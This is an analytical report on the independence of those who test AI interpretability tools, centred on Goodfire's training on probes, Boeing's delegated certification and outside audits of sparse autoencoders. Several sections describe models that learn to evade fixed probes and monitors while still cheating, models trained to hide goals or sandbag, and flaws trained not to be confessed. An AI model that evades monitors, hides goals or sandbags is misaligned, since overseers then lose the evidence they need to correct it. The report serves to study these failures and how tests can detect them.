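| Examiners at large national banks | OCC | OCC can restrict a bank's activities | OCC | One-year wait before senior examiners join the bank | Lead examiner, after about five years | Employed by the regulator |

In all four arrangements for a company's own staff, the company sets the checker's pay. A quality manager can have every formal power in the table and still depend for her bonus on a boss who is focused on production.

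### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' engineers do some of its certification work. It once appointed many of them individually, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose and managed the people who did this work, while the FAA supervised them as a group. These employees were supposed to act for the government, but Boeing paid and promoted them.

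Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016.

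A US House committee reported in September 2020 that, in an internal Boeing survey from late 2016, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers had put a countdown clock in a conference room to keep the project on schedule. The committee also found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

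The survey covered all of their work, so it can't show that pressure on a particular engineer caused the crashes. Independence also wouldn't have solved every problem. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, partly because Boeing's documents described it in fragments. The House committee also described disputes over other safety features in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing.

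A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each representative and assign advisers whom representatives can contact directly. It also lets the FAA fine supervisors who interfere with the representatives' work. Boeing also moved the representatives under different managers. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that this reorganization had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them, particularly in decisions about salaries and furloughs. In 2019 the FAA had also taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. It returned part of this work to Boeing in September 2025.

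Boeing's representatives had legal authority and a duty to the regulator, yet their employer could still punish them. An interpretability researcher could be in a similar position if her company gives her a formal veto over releases but lets the product team influence her promotion.

### How good the evidence is, and what separation costs

The best evidence concerns outside checkers. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared their judgements of the same banks and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. Banks failed more often where state examiners were more lenient. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient out of self-interest, such as hoping for a job at a bank. It pointed instead to their greater concern for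 the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. Removing a checker's financial interest may therefore leave much leniency in place.

Some evidence also supports rotation. Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), studied nearly 17,000 factory audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. The main evidence for the ban on consulting is the work by Biswas and colleagues on auditors' fees. Their results are consistent with better audits after 2002 but can't separate the effect of the ban from the effects of that year's other reforms.

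The case for separating staff within a company rests mostly on practice. Every American drug manufacturer must have a quality unit, so nobody can compare companies with and without one. Engineers and regulators have good reasons to trust this separation, including long experience of what goes wrong when production managers approve their own work, but their evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment.

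The drawbacks of separation are easier to see. When Congress asked in 2019 about taking all certification back from manufacturers, the FAA's acting head estimated that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year. According to the FDA's 2006 guidance, an effective quality system takes significant time and resources. Separation also causes delay, which can be dangerous. If a probe is missing lies, customers continue to rely on it while a quality unit reviews the corrected version.

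A related risk is that a cautious quality unit may spend its time checking signatures, because an inspector can easily see whether a company followed its written procedures, and neglect the harder question of whether a test would catch the fault. It might confirm that someone ran all 12 required tests on a lie-detection probe without noticing that none of them included a confident lie.

Checkers who are kept apart from the product also know less about it. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers partly because they understood the aircraft best, and the 2011 banking guidance let developers do some validation for a similar reason. Interpretability has few experts, and many already work for the companies that build or sell the tools. Rotating assessors would make the shortage worse. A nuclear inspector can spend seven years at a plant whose design hardly changes, but an assessor at an AI company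 might need months to learn its systems, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

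## Whether a tool sold for training models can still test them

If a tool has been used to train a model, it may no longer work as a test of that model, even when the company keeps its testers well away from its sales staff and nobody lies or cuts corners. Customers pay for better models, so a seller helps them train on whatever its tool measures. A good reading from the tool is then weaker evidence than it was before the training.

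### The exam paper in the drawer

Suppose a teacher gives her pupils mock exams all year and keeps the final paper locked away. She can learn a lot from their marks on the final about who understands the subject. One year she hands out the final paper in advance and drills the class on it. Some pupils learn the subject by working through it, while others memorise the answers. Everyone gets high marks, so she can no longer use them to tell who understands the subject. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: once people aim at a measure, it tends to stop being a good one. A held-out test is like the final paper when it was kept locked away, because nobody has used it to shape the model.

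Training on a probe can improve models while making the probe a less reliable test. Suppose the supplier of the made-up-citation probe has 100 versions of a model, and half of them often invent cases. The probe flags 90% of these bad versions and 10% of the good ones. If the supplier ships only the versions that pass, it ships 45 good ones and 5 bad ones, so 10% of the shipped versions are bad. Now suppose it instead trains all 100 versions until every one passes, and this fixes half of the bad versions while the other half pass without improving. There are now 75 good versions instead of 50, but passing is weaker evidence that a version is good, because 25% of the versions that pass are bad, up from 10%.

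Sellers of interpretability tools face commercial pressure to offer training, since customers want to fix their models more than to diagnose them. In *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Goodfire co-founders Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, Balsam said the company's deals start in the seven figures. Goodfire helps organisations understand their own models or adapt open ones, and sells monitoring in the same package. Balsam said much of the adaptation still used ordinary training methods, but that Goodfire wanted interpretability to guide more of it.

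### Intentional design

Goodfire calls this plan intentional design. McGrath, its chief scientist, described it in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026. He argued that developers currently work by "guess-and-check", training a model, evaluating it, adjusting the data and trying again, in the hope that their evaluations catch everything important. He would rather see what a model is about to learn from each example and then decide whether it should learn it.

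McGrath gives the example of a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to split the change that such a text would cause into labelled parts, some of them related to pirates. An engineer could then keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate speech. McGrath suggests that an AI model with a written constitution could eventually make such choices for every training example.

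McGrath's main principle is not to fight gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers to improve its score. If the data rewards pirate speech, deleting the pirate-speech part of each adjustment will fail, because the model will learn it another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that change what training favours.

McGrath also likes the plan because it gives interpretability researchers something to measure. He found most interpretability benchmarks unconvincing, whereas anyone can check whether a tool helped to produce the model a customer wanted. This is an advantage, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of effort predicts that if a company judges its tools by how well they improve models, its staff will spend less time testing whether the tools still detect faults afterwards.

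### Rewarding a model with probes

The first demonstration of intentional design was an attempt to reduce hallucination, the invention of facts. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. Checking every claim in a long answer is slow and expensive, so the Goodfire team did the checking once, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model with web search, to label claims as supported or invented. The team then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

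As Gemma generates text, one probe locates each factual claim and another estimates whether the claim is made up. When the second probe fires, Gemma must maintain, retract or correct the claim. During training, two more probes graded the retractions and corrections. The reward was that grade multiplied by scores for readability and for staying on topic, so a correction that scored well on the probe but made no sense received little reward.

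The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which stopped later claims from building on earlier mistakes. Another 13 came from fixing individual claims. Only 10 came from Gemma itself inventing less, so the training reduced the model's unaided hallucinations by much less than 58%. With the same monitor and inserted corrections but no training, Gemma's hallucinations fell by roughly 31%.

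Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimated that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,064. A customer with a limited budget therefore has a strong reason to train on the probe and use the slower, independent check as little as possible.

Goodfire's team described several safeguards. They ran the reward probes on an untouched copy of the original model, and gave the model in training only a score, not detailed information about how to change its activations. McGrath said in the podcast interview that the cruder method, training directly through a probe, fails almost at once. The team also chose a low-stakes problem and could check results against Gemini's web searches. McGrath said that the model became a bit incoherent if they trained it for too long, but that they never saw it subvert the probes.

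The grading probes identified good corrections equally well whether they read the trained model or the original, though this comparison used a single training run. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post that accompanies the paper, presents the finding as an early sign that training need not ruin interpretability as a test.

The probes that detected hallucinations in the trained model were not the ones that supplied the reward. McGrath's essay called it surprising that "the probe can still detect hallucinations" in that model, but Prasad and colleagues expected the detectors to keep working because they had never trained for or against them. On the trained model, the detectors' flags were right at least 85% of the time, but with corrections inserted they caught only 56% of the invented claims. The grading probes were the harder test, because the researchers did optimise against them.

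Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final marks, so any mistake it makes consistently would affect both. The team checked samples by hand to guard against this. Goodfire's post reports no degradation on standard benchmarks. In the paper's table, nine of the ten scores moved by a point or less, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The post doesn't mention this small drop.

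### Objections to the research

Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". Satya Benson's *goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) applied his warning to Goodfire. It argued that any interpretability method eventually degrades if developers optimise against it, and asked whether Goodfire was managing this risk properly.

People who replied to Benson disagreed about whether the details of Goodfire's approach matter. One noted that choosing which parts of a change to keep is different from punishing a model for bad thoughts. Another answered that this helps only if Goodfire can correctly interpret every part, since otherwise the pressure moves to the parts nobody understands. A third defended the general idea with an example from psychology. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain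 seems to reward or punish them according to their beliefs, yet compassion usually lasts a lifetime. The analogy shows that such a system is possible, but not how to build one.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended the research in a forum post, *It Is Reasonable To Research...* (2026). Developers already train models on the models' answers, which are only a stand-in for what the developers want, and Nanda saw no reason in principle to treat activations differently. He wanted experiments to settle which methods damage which tools. He also questioned how much there is to protect, since he knew of no lie detector he trusted. Nanda isn't neutral, since he has worked on such methods himself and Goodfire's essay thanks him for his comments.

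A commenter replied that detectors matter because they are the last check available. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still examine its reasoning and then its activations. If the developer trains on the activations too and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have improved or the detectors may have stopped working, and the developer has no further check to tell which. Nanda answered that interpretability is a collection of methods, some of which may still work when others fail. Whether they do is probably the main factual disagreement, and experiments can at least partly resolve it.

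On balance, the objection to doing the research is weak. Some developer will probably try these methods because they are cheap and seem to work, and it is better to find out how they fail on a 12-billion-parameter model than on a frontier one. Even one of Goodfire's sharper critics said the science was valuable, though he doubted that a company with its commercial interests was the right one to do it.

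### Objections to the sale

One critic replied to Nanda's post that he had missed the point, which, as this critic understood it, was that Goodfire planned to help frontier companies train on model internals for money. Nanda thought this would be a bad business plan because there are only about five possible buyers, and he doubted that any would pay much more than the cost of rediscovering the method, which he put at no more than about $25 million. He thought companies that adapt open models would be better customers. Critics asked where else the profits to justify a valuation above $1 billion would come from.

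McGrath broadly agreed with Nanda. In a forum discussion that month, he wrote that frontier companies would make terrible customers because they would want exclusive rights and have a strong incentive to copy the technique and cut Goodfire out. He said he would endorse using such methods in a frontier training run only after someone had found a strong solution to the problem of training and testing with the same tools. He also committed Goodfire to not working on self-improving superintelligence.

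But McGrath would not promise to turn frontier companies away, and his reasons were sensible. Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring, which he considered almost certainly harmless, or modest improvements such as fewer hallucinations. And any method it found that really made models safer would be worthless unless those companies used it. His critic then predicted that the most likely route to a frontier company was an acquisition. The Information reported that within months OpenAI's leaders were discussing one with Goodfire. The prediction was a good one, though nothing public shows that OpenAI's leaders wanted the company for its training methods.

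Another commenter worried about the burden of proof. Developers tend to assume that a useful technique is harmless until somebody shows otherwise, so a seller can do damage by supplying a method before anyone has tested its side effects. Nanda replied that outsiders could easily run the test, and that he would probably give it to a junior researcher. But outsiders can only test methods that the seller has published. In the podcast interview, McGrath said that Goodfire was being more "cagey" about intentional design than felt natural to him as a scientist, partly for commercial reasons and partly because some of the methods might prove dangerous. Both reasons are understandable, but this secrecy means that a customer could be using a method that no outside researcher can examine.

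Goodfire now advertises Silico beneath its research posts as "the platform for intentional model design". In its work on Ai2's models, Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to training examples and then tested targeted fixes. Changing the data in this way puts less direct pressure on a detector than using its score as a reward. However, a customer who keeps editing the data until the tool finds nothing wrong can no longer rely on that tool to test the model.

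The objection to the sale is therefore stronger than the objection to the research, but it depends on the buyer. A firm that trains an open model to invent fewer citations can check the result itself and does little harm if the probe becomes unreliable. A frontier developer that trained away signs of deception could leave everyone with less evidence about a much more dangerous model. Balsam said that he wouldn't currently recommend using these methods to make a model less deceptive, and that there might be some purposes for which nobody should ever use them.

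### Detectors after training

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. The best-known warning came from OpenAI, where researchers in 2025 penalised a model when its written reasoning showed signs of cheating. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises the result as showing that such a penalty can remove the visible evidence faster than it removes the cheating. Other researchers have since trained models with lie detectors or probes, which made the models honest in some experiments and evasive in others. The outcome depended on how good the detector was, how strong the training pressure was, and how close the researchers kept the model to its original state.

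*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers in Zurich and Tübingen trained small models directly against probes for harmfulness, keeping the probes fixed in some runs. In those runs, the models soon satisfied the probes completely but still complied with harmful requests, scoring above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. If a seller had reported only the probe scores, the training would have appeared completely successful.

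In other runs the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed, and behaviour did improve. In a similar experiment with probes for dishonesty, an honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. As a side effect, the models in the harmfulness runs hardly ever refused a request openly, and often changed the subject or produced garbled text.

The Zurich and Tübingen team then trained new probes from scratch on the improved models to see whether the property was still readable. On the measure used for Epic's sepsis alert, where 1 is perfect, the new probes scored 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty they scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Nanda had been more worried about updated probes than fixed ones because he expected repeated updating to eventually make a property hard to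 read. That didn't happen here, but the team left open whether it would with more intense training.

Zhou and Tao's own experiment shows that a good score needs a separate check, because a model can cheat almost constantly and still score perfectly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, and penalised it with monitors that had already passed a test. In six runs with two related monitors, the typical score at the end was zero, the best possible, but the share of answers that cheated ranged from 9% to 94%. The share varied widely even between runs that were identical except for the random starting point. The researchers could detect the difference only by running the model's programs on tests it had never seen. The experiment used one small model and three runs per monitor, so it can't show how common this is.

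Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a smaller study, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford. They found a probe that predicted almost perfectly whether a very small model had solved an arithmetic puzzle, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. High accuracy before training is therefore weak evidence of how a probe will behave as a training target, yet it is the figure a seller is most likely to advertise.

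Goodfire's result is consistent with the failures. Its team kept the reward probes on a separate copy of the model, trained fairly briefly, and chose a fault that the model could apparently correct fairly easily. Together, the experiments suggest that once a developer has trained on a detector, that detector's score is poor evidence on its own, but a new detector can often still find the problem. The experiments used small models and properties that researchers could label reliably. Nobody knows whether these findings hold for a frontier model that has a reason to hide something.

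### Keeping some tools for testing

McGrath's essay proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, whereas a developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before release and can use slower methods. He suggests sparse autoencoders for training. For testing, he would use AI agents that investigate a model at length, or activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations.

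A developer that trains a model with one interpretability tool can't reliably test it with another that works in nearly the same way, even if the two have different names. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful tools so far rest on a shared assumption about how models represent concepts, so a change that defeats one might defeat several. Zhou and Tao cite two studies from 2025 in which models that had learned to evade some probes also evaded probes they had never encountered.

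Keeping a detector out of the reward isn't enough either, because developers can also train on it by selecting models that pass. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing the held-out test by luck. If the developer trains 20 flawed versions and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, assuming the versions' luck is independent. This has the same effect as ratings shopping, even though there is only one evaluator and it is honest. Developers can prevent this by giving the detector to a different team, which tells the people training the model as little as possible and records how many times they have used the test.

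That team would also have to re-validate the detector on the finished model, looking up randomly chosen citations to check for invented ones and planting faults to test for deception. McGrath said in the podcast interview that before using intentional design on a frontier model he would want "reasonably serious auditing games", in which one group hides a fault and another tries to find it. Auditors should do at least as well as they would have without the new training methods. If they do worse, the developer has damaged its test, even if the model looks better.

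No seller appears to have made a binding promise to do all this. Goodfire has come closest, but its essay describes every solution, including the split between training and testing tools, as "currently hypothetical". McGrath has said what conditions he would endorse for frontier use, but they don't name a detector that Goodfire will never train on or a separate team to hold it, and a new owner could ignore them. A critic objected that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. Such agreements might have discouraged former staff from saying that they had seen a detector fail. McGrath replied that the agreements were no longer in Goodfire's default paperwork, and declined to go into detail.

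OpenAI's choice of Goodfire as an assessor makes a promise more urgent, because Goodfire also sells training tools and could one day test a model that its own methods had shaped. Auditors of American public companies are not allowed to check their own work, but no such rule covers AI.

Balsam's best reply is that Goodfire also sells monitors, so making models impossible to monitor would destroy one of its own products. That incentive should work for faults that customers notice. But Goodfire could protect its product by fitting new probes to each model it trains. An outside evaluator whose older detector had stopped working on that model would not get the new probes, and might not realise that its detector had failed.

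## How interpretability claims hold up in outside tests, and who publishes failures

Outsiders can check many claims about interpretability tools because AI developers have released models that anyone can download, and several organisations have released interpretability tools for them. Since early 2025, researchers have used both to run some fairly demanding tests. Most of the negative results concerned sparse autoencoders, the method behind Goodfire's first product, Ember, and some came from people who had hoped the method would do better.

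### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and had released a large set of them, Gemma Scope, for free. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported on their attempt to use the method for a practical task, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They trained detectors on harmful and harmless requests, with some of the harmful ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals). They then tested the detectors on different datasets and on jailbreaks not used in training. They thought sparse autoencoders might do better here because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

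An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. One with about 20 features handled familiar jailbreaks but did clearly worse on new ones, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations. It did worse than the probe trained on the original activations, probably because the reconstruction lost information that the detector needed.

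Google DeepMind's team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team was worried that people had found so few tasks on which the method beat simpler alternatives, and one bad result alone would not have changed its priorities. It still found the autoencoders useful for cleaning data, because they revealed formatting differences that a probe could have learned to detect instead of harmful intent.

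Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, cast doubt on even that use, since they got similar results with simpler methods. Researchers at MIT led the study, and two of its five authors also belonged to Google DeepMind's team. In a forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (SAE is short for sparse autoencoder), the researchers said that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard on a competing method, and that they "really wanted SAEs to win". A company selling an interpretability tool also wants it to win, and has more reason to avoid developing a strong alternative to test it against.

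*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection. Most of the team worked at Stanford, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid for part of the research. They took 500 concepts from the labels on Gemma Scope features and used various methods to make a model work each concept into its answers. An AI judge scored every answer from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scored 0 on any count got 0 overall.

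On steering, telling the model to include the concept scored 0.89 on average, LoRA (a form of extra training that takes little compute) scored 0.62, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.17. On detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, sparse autoencoders scored 0.70, while a program that only counted words scored 0.91. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick each feature, instead of relying on its published label, the detection score rose to 0.92 but the steering score did not improve. Wu's team had an interest in the outcome because its paper introduced a rival steering method, but the team also reported that this method scored 0.54, well below prompting.

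Two researchers at the Technical University of Denmark, funded by the Novo Nordisk Foundation and a Danish AI research centre, have since challenged the steering result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features by matching them to the topic tags that people had put on their own posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With the new labels, sparse autoencoders scored close to LoRA but still below prompting. The improvement is real but probably overstates how well the method works. Jørgensen and Hansen discarded features that hardly affected the output, then kept only the 50 best matches in each batch, and prompting also scored higher on these topics. An engineer who needs one particular feature, such as doubt about a citation, may still not find it. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it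 less useful in a finished product.

These results are bad for a company that sells sparse autoencoders but good for one that sells probes, and Goodfire's platform includes both.

### Convincing labels from untrained networks

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how well an AI model can use the labels on its features to predict which new text will activate them. Good predictions do not necessarily mean that the autoencoder has found a concept learned by the model being studied.

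In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol replaced the weights of several language models with random numbers, erasing what the models had learned, and then trained sparse autoencoders on them. The resulting features often scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as features from trained models, especially for the larger models. One possible reason is that text has its own patterns, which remain after it passes through a random network. The random networks' features mostly responded to single words, whereas features from the later layers of trained models were more abstract, but the standard metrics did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders may still find real computations in trained models.

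A list of labelled features is therefore weak evidence unless the seller has run the same procedure on a scrambled copy of the model. The law firm's supplier might label a feature "court case" when it only responds to the "v." in case names, and a network that has learned nothing could easily have a similar feature.

A year later, researchers from HSE University in Moscow and several other institutions randomised the tool instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held some parts of each autoencoder at or near random values during training. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal ones. This is slightly weaker evidence against autoencoders than the scores suggest, because in the most successful version each feature's direction could still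 turn by up to 37 degrees, so it could still have learned something real.

Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew what the autoencoders should find. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of all the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally look respectable. The autoencoders recovered the common features and missed the rare ones. A safety tool needs to find the rare ones, because people would notice constant deception without an interpretability tool.

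### Anthropic's circuit tracing

Circuit tracing is more ambitious because it is meant to show how features combine to produce an answer. The method replaces part of a model's computation on one prompt with more readable features and draws a graph of which features influenced which. When researchers gave a small Google model a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to features for Texas and then to features for saying "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

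Anthropic's researchers published their main results with the method in March 2025 and reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The figure is rough because they judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. Still, it means the method gave little or nothing on about three-quarters of the prompts, and toolmakers rarely publish a failure rate like that.

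Anthropic released the method publicly two months later (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations then pooled their attempts to reproduce and extend it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported that these attempts had reproduced many of the original findings on smaller models, but also listed serious faults. In many graphs, the part of the computation that the features failed to explain was large enough to hide the important steps. For addition, the graphs showed something like a lookup table, although other researchers had evidence that models add numbers by a geometric method. The check was useful but not independent, because both lead authors had worked on the original research at Anthropic.

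Goodfire ran its own test of circuit tracing on a problem with a partly known answer. Earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2, a small and old OpenAI model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that the method found relevant features without being told where to look, but that these features did not match the earlier account. The most influential feature for one answer favoured large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would push the model towards 62 even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire hand-picked the features it displayed, partly for clarity, so its post gives no success rate comparable to Anthropic's. Anthropic is a shareholder in Goodfire, though the mixed result doesn't suggest that Goodfire skewed the test in Anthropic's favour.

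### How a blind audit works

In most of these tests, researchers knew what they were looking for, but safety auditors often don't. In a blind audit, the kind of auditing game McGrath wanted, people search for a planted flaw without knowing what it is.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers ran a well-known test in which four teams investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to please the automated graders used in its training, even when users would not want the result. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and they found the goal using sparse autoencoders among other methods. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. This suggests that access helps, but it is little evidence about interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Three successes among four teams are also compatible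 with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

Another game that year used models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, which is called sandbagging. Auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the sandbaggers.

Human teams are expensive, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit thousands of times. The researchers worked at Anthropic, in its fellowship programme, at the University of Freiburg and at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They trained 14 flaws into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two models that Ember served. One flaw was a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and another was inventing citations when users asked for sources on AI safety. For each flaw they made four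 models, combining two ways to teach the flaw with two ways to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models in total.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. After a fixed amount of work, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

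The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a helper model to write many openings, which the flawed model continued as plain text outside its usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders, which the researchers took from Goodfire's free release, made little difference on any group of models. A steering method meant to make the models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then reported faults they didn't have, which wasted the agent's time.

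The average effect of the five internal tools depended heavily on how the researchers had made the models. On models that learned their flaw from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession, the tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. A seller that could choose the test models would choose the first kind, because they make the tools look better.

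Some of the failures came from the agent. On a model that cheated at programming tasks, the autoencoders pointed to features for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions and missed the flaw. The autoencoders helped a great deal in one group of runs, where the model was biased against AI regulation. The agent found this bias once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with the autoencoders, but 15 times with each of two tools that did not use the model's internals. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at release, and the much stronger agents available by late 2026 might make better use of the same evidence.

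The success rates are generous because an agent gets ten guesses and receives full credit if one is right, even if the other nine are wrong. All 56 models had a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often a tool would raise suspicion about a sound model. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that narrow training leaves readable traces inside a model, whereas a flaw that emerged gradually might not leave them.

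### Testing a tool without trusting its seller

A blind audit can measure a tool fairly even if the seller is biased. For example, several law firms that want to know whether a supplier's interpretability tool finds hidden flaws could pay a university to prepare 40 models, half with a planted flaw, and keep secret which are which. One team of auditors would use the tool, and an equally skilled team would work without it. If the team with the tool found 13 flaws and the other found 8, the tool probably helped to find about five more. If the team with the tool also wrongly flagged six sound models and the other flagged two, the tool probably caused about four more false alarms.

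The seller can supply the tool and even train the auditors, but it can't steer them towards the right answers because it doesn't know what those answers are. If the tool reports no flaw, the university knows whether the model had none or the tool missed one.

A test with planted flaws protects buyers only while the flaws stay secret. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and training data, so anyone can repeat their work, but a seller can also tune its tool to do well on those 14 flaws. Buyers would therefore need new flaws for each serious test, and someone other than the seller would have to choose how to plant them.

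### Have outsiders repeated the sellers' results?

*AuditBench* tested Goodfire's autoencoders on a new task, so it is an outside test but not a replication of Goodfire's own experiments. It is unclear whether anyone outside the company has reproduced its best-known result, the reduction in hallucinations. Another team could try, because both models in the experiment were publicly available, but it would have to redo the training as well as the scoring. Outsiders can't repeat work on a customer's private model unless the customer gives them access.

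Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by its chief executive, Eric Ho, presents sparse autoencoders as a method that already works and will improve with more computing power. Ho says that success is not guaranteed, but the essay leaves out most of the negative findings. Its 11 references include none of the negative studies from Google DeepMind, MIT, Stanford or Bristol, though one is a survey that discusses the method's flaws. A customer who relied on the essay would not learn that a simple probe had outperformed sparse autoencoders, though an essay about optimism need not be a balanced review.

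### Who published bad news

The organisations that published adverse findings about interpretability tools mostly had no sales to lose.

| Kind of organisation | Source | Adverse finding | Its own tool? | Did it sell the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer (Google DeepMind) | Smith and colleagues | Sparse autoencoders lost to linear probes | Yes | No, gave it away |
| AI developer (Anthropic) | Circuit-tracing research, March 2025 | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | Yes | No, later gave it away |
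| AI developer with outside researchers (Anthropic, Freiburg, MATS) | Sheshadri and colleagues | Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, cut success from 35.5% to 30.9%; Goodfire's autoencoders helped little | Petri only | No |
| University with AI developer's staff (MIT, Google DeepMind) | Kantamneni and colleagues | Simple methods matched sparse autoencoders | Partly | No |
| University (Stanford) | Wu and colleagues | Sparse autoencoders, and the team's own method, lost to prompting | Partly | No |
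| Universities (Bristol, HSE) | Heap and colleagues; Korznikov and colleagues | Standard scores barely separate real learning from randomness | No | No |
| Seller (Goodfire) | Cammarata; Tigges and colleagues | Readable neurons weaken the case for sparse autoencoders | Yes | Yes, but had moved on to Silico |

The third row is some evidence of independence. Anthropic's staff and fellows reported poor results for Petri, which Anthropic published, and for autoencoders from Goodfire, which Anthropic partly owns. But the stakes were low, since Petri is free and the autoencoders were a year old by then.

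No seller in the table reported that a product it was still selling had failed. Goodfire came closest in its paper on hallucinations, which reported a success but also disclosed the unflattering number of invented claims its detectors missed. There are few sellers and most are young, so the gap in the table doesn't show that they hide failures. But without an example from a seller, nobody can use Google DeepMind's candour to predict how a company would behave if half its revenue depended on autoencoders, because DeepMind gave its own away.

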